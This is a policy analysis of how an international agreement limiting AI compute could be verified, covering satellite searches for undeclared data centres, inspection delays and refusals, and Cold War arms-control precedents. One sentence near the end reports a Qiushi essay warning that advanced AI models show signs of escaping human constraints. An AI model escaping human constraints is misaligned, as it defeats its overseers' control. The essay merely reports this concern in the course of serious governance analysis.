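Even an accurate search would produce mostly false alarms, because undeclared data centres would be rare among a country's large buildings. In an illustrative case, a country has 100,000 large buildings, of which 10 are undeclared data centres. A first test of satellite images catches 90% of the undeclared sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. A second test, applied only to the flagged buildings, catches 90% of the undeclared sites among them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The last row adds a third test as accurate as the second.

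| Stage | Undeclared sites on the list | Ordinary buildings on the list | Chance that a listed building is an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| After the first test | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second test | About 8 | About 50 | 14% |
| After a third test | About 7 | 2 or 3 | 75% |

A country with no undeclared sites would have almost as many buildings on the list after two tests, about 50 instead of 58. The number of alarms depends mainly on how many ordinary buildings a country has, so it is very weak evidence of whether the government is cheating.

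On these figures, using a quota of 20 inspections a year to visit randomly chosen buildings on the list would give only about a one-in-six chance of finding any of the undeclared sites after the first test alone. After the second test, the chance would be about 97%. A second sensor would therefore help far more than a larger quota.

Inspectors are less likely to succeed if the country has only one secret site. That site would have an 81% chance of passing both tests, in which case it would be one of about 51 buildings on the list. If inspectors visited twenty of the listed buildings at random in a year, they would have about a one-in-three chance of finding it. They could remove each building from the list once they had cleared it, but visiting them all would take nearly three years.

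The calculation assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, which may not be true. An optical test and a thermal test could both wrongly flag a food factory with working chillers, for example. If the second test wrongly flagged 30% of the buildings that the first had wrongly flagged, about 300 of them would remain on the list, and the chance that any one building on it was an undeclared site would be less than 3%. Declarations and electricity records are useful partly because they can reveal a different kind of mistake.

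If the rules allowed a visit only when a breach was more likely than not, the two tests alone would not justify visiting any of the 58 buildings, even though about eight were undeclared data centres. A lower standard would be more sensible, perhaps two independent signs and no convincing explanation. Most visits would then be to innocent sites, so an inspection should not imply guilt. Penalties would need much stronger evidence, such as chips that inspectors had found and counted.

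Inspections could discourage cheating even if they were not certain to find it. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the American secretary of state, who told Congress in 1988 that no verification was 100% certain but that the INF Treaty's was good enough. A government considering a secret data centre would have to weigh the chance of being caught over several years and the chance that an employee would report it.

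### Could inspectors arrive in time?

*Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) reports that satellites often revisit a place several times a day, so analysts would rarely have to wait long for a picture. Most of the delay before an inspection would come from the procedure.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would get inspectors to a site quickly by the standards of arms control. If the accuser first asked for an explanation, the host could take five days to answer and another day to admit inspectors. The total would be six days plus the time the council took to decide, for which the draft sets no deadline. The table shows how much of a forbidden training run a site could finish in six days if its chips worked at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

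| H100-equivalents | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 21 times the limit | Twice the limit | 2% of the limit |
| 10,000 | Twice the limit | 21% of the limit | 0.2% of the limit |
| 1,000 | 21% of the limit | 2% of the limit | 0.02% of the limit |

The procedure would be fast enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but often too slow for the draft's limit of 10²⁴. If the accuser went straight to the council and the council agreed at once, a site with 10,000 H100s would have only 24 hours before inspectors got access, enough for about a third of a 10²⁴ FLOP run. But the run might have begun long before anyone noticed the building.

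A guilty host could also use the delay to remove the chips. A thousand H100s would fill at most ten 12-metre containers, and ten lorries could leave in a night. Moving 100,000 chips would take far longer and be much easier to see. But as with the vehicles at Isfahan, images would not show what the lorries were carrying.

Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. Once the council had called for an inspection, their draft would let officials from a party watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. That could work if the officials were already nearby. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach declared sites within 12 hours of an international airport, but a secret site could be anywhere and might take longer to reach.

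Searching vehicles would not stop the host from sending a finished model over the internet and erasing the original. The inspectors might then find power equipment and empty racks, which would suggest a data centre had been there but would not show what it had computed. At Dair Alzour, by contrast, uranium particles remained in the ground after Syria levelled the building.

Finding a site during construction would give inspectors months instead of days to act. But a visit before the chips arrived might prove little, because inspectors in an empty hall could not tell what the host meant to install. The Americans who inspected the bare tunnels at Kumchang-ri had the same problem. Inspectors would therefore need a right to return.

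Negotiators could also require a suspected site to switch off its chips as soon as a party requested an inspection, so that computing stopped while the parties argued. The draft already requires chips to be switched off if the treaty's technical body cannot verify their use, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that they stayed off.

That would stop the host from gaining by delay, but it would be unreasonable to shut down a factory or hospital on evidence that was wrong six times out of seven. The rule would make more sense where the host admitted the building was a data centre and disputed only its purpose.

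### Whose images would count?

Governments may have the sharpest images, but they are reluctant to reveal how good their satellites are. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a division to receive and protect such material. Yet the technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received, without filtering. If Japan submitted secret images of a Chinese site, China would be entitled to see them, so a government in Japan's position might prefer not to report what it had seen.

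The draft's definition of national technical means also covers cyber operations and intercepted signals. Such evidence might show what a building was for, which images often cannot. But it would be even harder to share, because the host could fix the security flaw once it knew how the accuser had got in.

Commercial images avoid much of this difficulty. A government could use a secret image to find a building, then buy a commercial one to support its request. The accused and the council could then examine the same picture.

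Governments may restrict the images that satellite companies sell. According to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026), an article on an aviation company's blog, the American government asked commercial satellite companies to stop releasing images of Iran and the Gulf soon after the war began in 2026. The request was voluntary and had no end date. Planet, one of the largest companies, delayed its images of the area by two weeks. In two weeks, 10,000 H100 chips could perform nearly five times the computing allowed under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

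The same article reports that the investigative group Bellingcat partly got round the restrictions by using radar data from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellite to map probable damage. Radar could similarly reveal a new hall during a blackout. An inspectorate would therefore benefit from contracts with companies in several countries. Parties could also promise not to restrict the images the inspectorate orders of one another's territory, although they might break that promise in a war.

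Forged satellite images are another risk. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists manipulated satellite images among the dangers of AI-generated false information. An accuser could add cooling towers to a picture of a warehouse, or a host could remove them from a picture of a data centre. A guilty host could also dismiss a genuine picture as a fake.

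An inspectorate could guard against forged images by getting them directly from the satellite operator instead of accepting copies from the accuser. It could then compare them with older images and with a second operator's. A forger would have to alter all of these consistently. These checks would not help with an image that was genuine but misunderstood, like Powell's pictures of Taji.

A visit would usually expose a forged image, since inspectors would find that the cooling towers it showed did not exist. The damage would be much greater if a government used the same image to justify an attack.

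### What if the host refuses?

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, or presume that it indicated a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The choice matters when most of the suspected buildings are innocent. Suppose the host refused entry to 90% of the undeclared sites and 20% of the innocent buildings left after the two tests. It would turn inspectors away from about seven undeclared sites and ten innocent buildings, so a refusal would raise the chance that a building was an undeclared site from 14% to only about 42%.

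Better managed access would make a refusal stronger evidence of a secret data centre. If hosts trusted inspectors with their secrets and refused entry to only 5% of buildings without a secret data centre, a refusal would raise the chance that a building contained one to about 75%. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that punishing the refusal itself would be safer than assuming that the building contained a secret data centre.

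Some penalties could be automatic. Under a cap on total compute, the closed building could count against the host's allowance, at a capacity estimated from the building's cooling equipment. The host could end the penalty by admitting inspectors. This would be proportionate and would not require anyone to prove what was inside, but a state that had already decided to break the agreement might ignore it.

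The draft by Scher and colleagues allows much harsher measures. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. But these decisions also require consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also veto UN Security Council action.

The draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including seizing chips, bombing data centres and sabotaging AI development by cyberattack. A party would need "credible evidence" that a state or other actor was developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to. The draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to say publicly what would make it stop. Other parties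 would promise not to retaliate.

The council reviews these actions only afterwards, so they need no prior vote. The draft would therefore make it procedurally easier for the United States to bomb a suspected data centre in China than to inspect it. Scher and colleagues defend the provision, arguing that states would consider such attacks anyway and that written rules could restrain them. It would still be safer to make inspection easier than bombing, for example by removing the accused state's veto.

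Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would turn to sabotage even without a treaty. They expect that if a state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will respond with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the threat could discourage states from trying.

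A threat of sabotage could persuade an innocent state to admit inspectors and clear itself. But a saboteur would need better evidence than an inspector, because attacking an innocent site would do far more harm than inspecting one. If a government attacked all 58 buildings on the illustrative list, about 50 of its targets would be innocent. It would probably concentrate on large, well-known AI projects instead, so the small hidden sites that satellites are likely to miss would be the least exposed to attack.

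Attacks can also prevent inspections that might have settled the matter, as Israel's bombing of Iran did at the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. After an attack on a data centre, a government might expel the inspectors and move its remaining chips to undeclared sites.

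## Would a state accept monitoring from space but refuse inspectors?

A government can expel inspectors, but anyone may photograph its data centres from orbit, because a country controls its airspace but not outer space, which nobody owns. Since satellites don't need its permission, a state that accepts satellite monitoring in an agreement is promising not to hide its sites or interfere with the satellites, and letting other parties use the pictures as evidence against it.

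A ban on concealment could leave a site easier to attack, because a roof or net over a substation may protect it from drones as well as block the view from above. If a satellite finding can trigger an inspection, a state that agrees to satellite monitoring has also gone some way towards accepting inspectors.

### The legal right to look

The freedom to photograph other countries from space took years to establish. Dorn (1987), in *Peacekeeping Satellites*, describes how the Soviet Union campaigned at the United Nations in the early 1960s to have American spy satellites treated as illegal. American diplomats replied that observing a country from space was like observing it from the high seas, and the United States briefed its closest allies in private to win their support. On 9 September 1963 a Soviet delegate addressed the UN's legal subcommittee on space without repeating the complaint.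 The Soviet Union apparently had its own spy satellites by then. That July, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered to show satellite photographs to Belgium's foreign minister.

Governments later argued over whether civilian satellite operators should need the consent of the countries they photographed. Kaiser (2016), in *Time for Improvement*, reports a narrower Soviet proposal from 1979, which would have required a country's approval only to distribute images of it sharper than 50 metres. That rule would have let host states block the distribution of even Europe's free 10-metre Sentinel-2 images.

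In December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted 15 principles on remote sensing, none of which requires the consent of the country being photographed. Principle IV forbids operators to harm that country's "legitimate rights and interests". Principle XII entitles it to the data about its territory at a reasonable cost.

Both principles would give a host little protection if it cited them against an accuser. As Kaiser explains, they are not binding and exclude military and security uses. They cover only sensing that helps to manage natural resources, land use and the environment. The law on spy satellites rests mainly on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and on decades of states tolerating each other's satellites.

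Negotiators could still borrow from Principle XII and let a host see every image that another party uses against it. The host could then challenge mistakes, though it would also learn what the analysts had noticed.

### Why proof of compliance can cost too much

Inspections need a state's consent, and a state may refuse them even if it is complying with an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the access proving compliance also reveals secrets a rival could use in a war or an arms race. They consider this the main obstacle to arms control.

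Their mathematical model has two states, one of which might secretly arm. An agreement would save both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and part of that saving can reward the first state for complying. Satellites and spies are enough to support an agreement if the reward the state risks losing is at least as large as what it can expect to gain by cheating. Leaving out a discount for delay, the condition is:

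(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the agreement, G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 30, G is 100 and k is 5. If cheating has a 20% chance of success in each period, the other side must be able to detect at least 38% of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30% and nothing else changes, that minimum rises to 76%. Monitoring therefore has to be much better when cheating works quickly, and a forbidden training run might take weeks, compared with years to build a battleship.

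When satellites and spies do not reveal enough, the state can open its facilities. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of openness would always make an agreement possible if openness did not harm the host militarily. It usually does, which limits how much access the host can safely allow. If the rival needs more access than that to be reassured, they will not reach an agreement, even though both would have been better off with one.

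The limits on warships between the world wars fit this argument. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers would soon notice one under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its Admiralty feared that visitors would discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level".

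In the 1990s, Iraq had reason to fear that weapons inspections would endanger Saddam Hussein. The office that concealed its weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. When Iraq obstructed inspectors, American officials took this as a sign that it still had forbidden weapons.

These cases show that the trade-off is real, but don't prove that it is the main reason for most failures. Coe and Vaynman studied only three settings, but chose ones that differed widely in period, weapons and states. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians argue about verification largely because the trade-off is so severe.

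### What would a data centre give away?

The severity of the trade-off at a data centre would depend on what the inspectors had to check, because counting chips requires much less access than checking a training run.

| Secret | Satellite images | Inspectors who count chips | Inspectors who check training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location and power supply | Visible at most large sites | Also the layout indoors | Also the layout indoors |
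| Type and number of chips | A rough estimate | Revealed | Revealed |
| Customers | Rarely | Perhaps, from labels or separate enclosures | Probably, from activity logs |
| Model weights | No | No, if inspectors cannot connect to the computers | At risk if inspectors handle the model |
| Military work | Perhaps, from the site's surroundings | Perhaps, from rooms that the host closes | Probably its scale and timing |

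Satellites already expose potential targets. Analysts estimate a site's power from its transformers and cooling equipment, which an attacker might bomb to shut the site down. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* suggests that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals. A monitoring agreement would add little to this danger at sites listed in public databases, but it would matter more for a secret military data centre that the host had to declare. Baker thinks states could accept declaring even secret sites, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

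Counting chips could embarrass China in particular. If smugglers have supplied about a third of its AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates, American inspectors would see the smuggled chips on the racks, and serial numbers might help them trace the smugglers. The inspectors might also discover that China had fewer working chips than its rivals believed. Britain's Admiralty had a similar fear about its stocks. American companies often announce how many chips they have, so a count would reveal less about them.

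**Model weights** are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Inspectors who only counted chips would have no reason to connect anything to the computers. Inspectors who repeated parts of a training run would need a copy of the model, unless they worked entirely on equipment that the host also controlled.

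The same chips may serve companies, researchers and intelligence agencies. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask what chips the operator has, how they are connected and how heavily they were used. Daley points out that the answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

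The trade-off therefore looks fairly mild for a chip count at a commercial site and severe for checks on training. Coe and Vaynman draw a similar contrast in nuclear inspections, where a state can more easily open a few large plants that produce nuclear material to inspectors than the many military bases where engineers could turn the material into bombs.

### Does better analysis make the problem worse?

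Daley accepts that new technology can ease the trade-off by letting verifiers learn more from a distance, but argues that it also lets a rival infer more from harmless-looking data. A series of reports on total chip use could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of faults could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store all of this data and analyse it again with better AI in a few years.

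Daley expects a vicious circle. A host that fears such inferences will share less data, so its rival will be less certain that the host is complying. The rival's domestic critics will then demand more access, which will make the host more fearful. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The building-wide power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated could show, without exposing any code, that a site was training a model, so better analysis would replace a more intrusive check. But a rival with a year of readings could work out when a company trained its models and how long each run took. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues more generally that monitoring and intelligence gathering are closely connected, although officials who do the monitoring dislike the comparison.

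Daley does not measure how much a rival could learn this way, so it is hard to say whether the harm would outweigh the benefit. The argument also applies to satellite images, because analysts can re-examine old ones with better software. A host would not remove that exposure by refusing to sign an agreement.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which would let the host verify what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. For example, the power meter might report only whether it had detected training and then erase the readings. Researchers have tested ways to limit disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that these tests do not show the methods would work against a determined state. No filter could restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

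### Who has refused inspections before?

The Soviet Union refused foreign inspections for much of the Cold War. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each superpower photograph the other from aircraft. According to Dorn, Khrushchev called this a "bald espionage plot" and accused the West of wanting to plant spies disguised as inspectors. His fear was reasonable, since pictures that reassured the United States would also have helped it choose targets.

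Soviet policy was less rigid by 1963. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both governments expected some visits. Daley sees the two numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each side could tolerate, and notes that the two sides also disagreed about how the inspections would work. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

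In the same year, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to spy satellites but would not accept as many inspectors as the United States wanted. This is good evidence that a state may tolerate satellites while resisting inspectors. That resistance also limited the agreement, which could not cover activities that outsiders were unable to check.

At the end of the missile crisis in 1962, Cuba refused to let the International Red Cross oversee the removal of Soviet missiles, although both superpowers had agreed to this. An AI agreement could face the same problem if a country that hosts another country's chips refuses inspectors.

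Soviet policy on inspections changed in the years before the INF Treaty of 1987. Coe and Vaynman find that the Soviet leadership came to believe its military used secrecy mainly to hide bureaucracy and incompetence. On that view, inspectors might embarrass the generals but would do little to change the balance of power.

Some of the strongest resistance then came from US officials. The United States had proposed inspections of missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", but its own officials decided they could not accept such inspections at home because they worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA even suggested dropping inspections altogether. The treaty allowed only narrower visits. A government may therefore demand access to another country's sites until it considers what inspectors would see at its own.

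China raised a different objection in the 1996 negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its representative, Sha Zukang, said the treaty's international sensor network should provide the main evidence for an inspection. He said national technical means, such as satellites, could only supplement it because countries' capabilities differed so much. According to the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996), China also "categorically" opposed inspections based on human intelligence and wanted any inspection to be a last resort. Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* lists possible abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held firm until late in the talks.

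China now has many satellites of its own, so it has less reason to object that other states can see more than it can. But if it still opposed the use of human sources, an AI agreement could not use whistleblowers' reports to trigger inspections, and those reports may be the best way to find the smallest data centres.

In July 2001, the United States rejected an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no permanent verification body. Negotiators had spent more than six years on the protocol, which would have introduced declarations and visits. American officials said it would endanger national security and confidential business information without reliably exposing cheats. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls and biodefence, so commercial secrecy was only part of the reason.

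Biotechnology is a worrying precedent for AI. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its owner may have trade secrets unrelated to any of them. A data centre's uses are similarly mixed, though a large one is far easier to find than a fermenter. American AI companies could object to foreign inspectors for much the same reasons as drug companies did in 2001.

### France's proposal for a satellite agency

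In May 1978 the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed an international agency to monitor disarmament from space. Most countries had no spy satellites and had to rely on what the superpowers chose to tell them. France said in a memorandum to the United Nations that the proposed International Satellite Monitoring Agency would advance disarmament and strengthen international confidence. The parties to each treaty would decide how the agency should help verify it, and the UN Security Council could also ask the agency to investigate a dispute.

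The UN General Assembly voted by 121 to none to study the idea, and the 18 abstentions came from the Soviet bloc and the United States. Dorn reports that 38 governments later sent their views and that most supported the proposal, some with questions about cost and access to data. Egypt, India and Spain said they were willing to join. Only Cuba and the United States opposed it.

The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It thought members would struggle to agree on who could make decisions and see the data. It also argued that satellite images are hard to interpret without other intelligence, that the agency would cost too much and that the parties to a treaty could verify compliance better themselves. In 1981, a group of UN experts found no legal obstacle to creating the agency. But the superpowers apparently blocked discussion of it at a UN space conference the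 next year, and governments never created it.

The proposal probably failed because it needed help from the two countries with the least to gain. They already had satellite images, and sharing them would have ended an advantage they held over other countries. Even some supporters had doubts. In 1982 the Netherlands questioned whether all countries would accept "indiscriminate" collection of information about them.

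An agency for AI would face fewer technical problems, because it could buy commercial images instead of launching satellites. It could also give smaller countries evidence that did not come from the United States or China. But the images would not settle whether a building is a data centre or who may order a visit, and similar questions were among the American objections in the 1970s.

### Where governments and companies stand

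The American government is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors soon. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. At an earlier White House meeting with technology executives, he said companies could regulate themselves. They signed a voluntary, non-binding commitment that creates no supervisory body, according to *When AI Takes Control of Weapons Systems*, a Common Dreams opinion article critical of the president.

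Some American sceptics oppose even verifiable limits. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, argues that China would benefit if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. It also argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, so counting and capping it like weapons would not work well. The second objection is persuasive for software but weaker for large data centres, which verifiers can count. Whether a limit helped China would depend on its terms and on China's compliance, since a cap could preserve an American lead if China honoured it but end that lead if China evaded it.

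China's official language on the dangers of AI has become stronger. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Such concerns give China a reason to want limits on AI, but they don't mean it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

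So far, Washington and Beijing have found it easier to agree on promises than on ways to verify them. Kritski and Almeida (2026) note in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May, though neither side was prepared to slow down. An agreement on a channel for talks followed in September, and "joint guardrails" were announced in November. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses an older understanding that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be almost impossible to check from space, and an inspector would need access to some of the most secret systems either country has.

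AI companies have been more willing than the American government to call for international rules. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI that improves itself. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, describes the report as a call for multilateral arms control and says the company understated how hard that would be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since warned the UN Security Council that mismanaged AI could endanger all of humanity. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked the council for international cooperation and political oversight, Common Dreams reports. But a company could sincerely support oversight in general and still resist letting a rival government's inspectors near its models, which is much harder to accept.

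Other countries would matter because American and Chinese companies also use data centres abroad. Daley says a real agreement would need help from states that host chips and cloud services. Inspectors at an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, for example, would need the Emirati government's consent, and Washington might also expect a say. The INF Treaty raised a similar problem, and the countries hosting American and Soviet missiles consented to inspections in separate agreements.

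These positions could change quickly, so refusals made this year may not be a reliable guide to what states will accept next year. Uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to the publisher's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) on the New Books Network. The Soviet reversal under Mikhail Gorbachev is an example. Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September and was discussing guardrails with Xi two months later.

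### Who would gain from each bargain?

Negotiators could ask for three levels of access. The table shows the limits that each level might support at sites above roughly 10 MW.

| Bargain | What the host accepts | Limits it might support | Who would gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | A ban on concealment, and the use of images as evidence | A freeze on large new sites | Secretive states, and those with good satellites |
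| Satellites with cooperative measures or instruments | Declarations, displays on request, and sensors at or near the site | Shutdowns, or a ban on all training at certain sites | States and companies with valuable models to protect |
| Satellites with a few inspections a year | Short visits under managed access | Registration of sites, or a cap on chips | States worried about hidden sites, and innocent states under suspicion |

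Monitoring by satellite alone would expose the fewest new secrets, so it would be the easiest agreement for both the United States and China to accept. But it would put the United States at a disadvantage. American data centres appear in building permits, lawsuits and company filings, while China publishes less, so American analysts would have to rely more on satellite images. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when the United States wanted inspections partly because its own society was already open. A state planning to cheat with small sites would also prefer satellite-only monitoring, because satellites would probably miss them.

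Under the second bargain, the host would help outsiders see more. The nuclear agreement that Morić and Korda propose, for example, would keep New START's limits on launchers and warheads and revive notifications between the parties. An AI version could require each side to declare its sites and uncover cooling equipment on request. It could also let the verifier choose an hour when the host must shut down a hall, so that a thermal satellite could check which cooling units served that hall.

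Sensors could add evidence without anyone entering the computer halls. In a nuclear disarmament volume edited by Göttsche and Glaser, Glaser and Niemeyer suggest placing sensors near sensitive sites or using perimeter monitoring, as the INF Treaty did at missile factories. At a data centre, monitors at the gate could check deliveries for AI chips without revealing what the computers were doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency has been reluctant to use perimeter checks for nuclear material, partly because it deals with material in bulk. Chips can be counted individually, so perimeter checks might suit them better.

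Companies would probably prefer this arrangement to visits, since it keeps outsiders away from their models. It would also appeal to China if the instruments did not identify the chips, though gate checks would identify them. Cankaya's more ambitious draft proposal, explained in the forum post *If you can't trust then verify*, would let rivals who do not trust each other verify what is happening inside a data centre. But foreign specialists would still have to install or test most instruments, so a government that refused all foreign visitors could accept only declarations, displays and sensors outside its borders.

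A small quota of inspections would be most useful to a state that suspected hidden data centres. The illustrative search described earlier left 58 suspicious buildings, of which about eight were undeclared sites. Three random visits would have about a 36% chance of finding at least one of the eight, and seven visits about a 67% chance. If only one of 51 listed buildings were an undeclared site, the chances would fall to about 6% and 14%. Seven visits could therefore be much more useful than three against widespread cheating, but neither number would reliably expose a single undeclared site.

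Inspections would let the United States check for smuggled chips and undeclared Chinese sites. But China could then inspect some of the world's most advanced data centres, including any that also did military work, so American officials might withdraw their own proposal, as they did in the 1980s. An innocent state could use inspections to clear itself after a false alarm.

Both governments would have less reason to accept any of the three bargains if one of them expected to win the race outright. Daley argues that advance warning of large training runs is attractive when neither side thinks a small lead will last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would lose by giving its rival that warning, and might refuse even to promise not to cover the roofs of its data centres.
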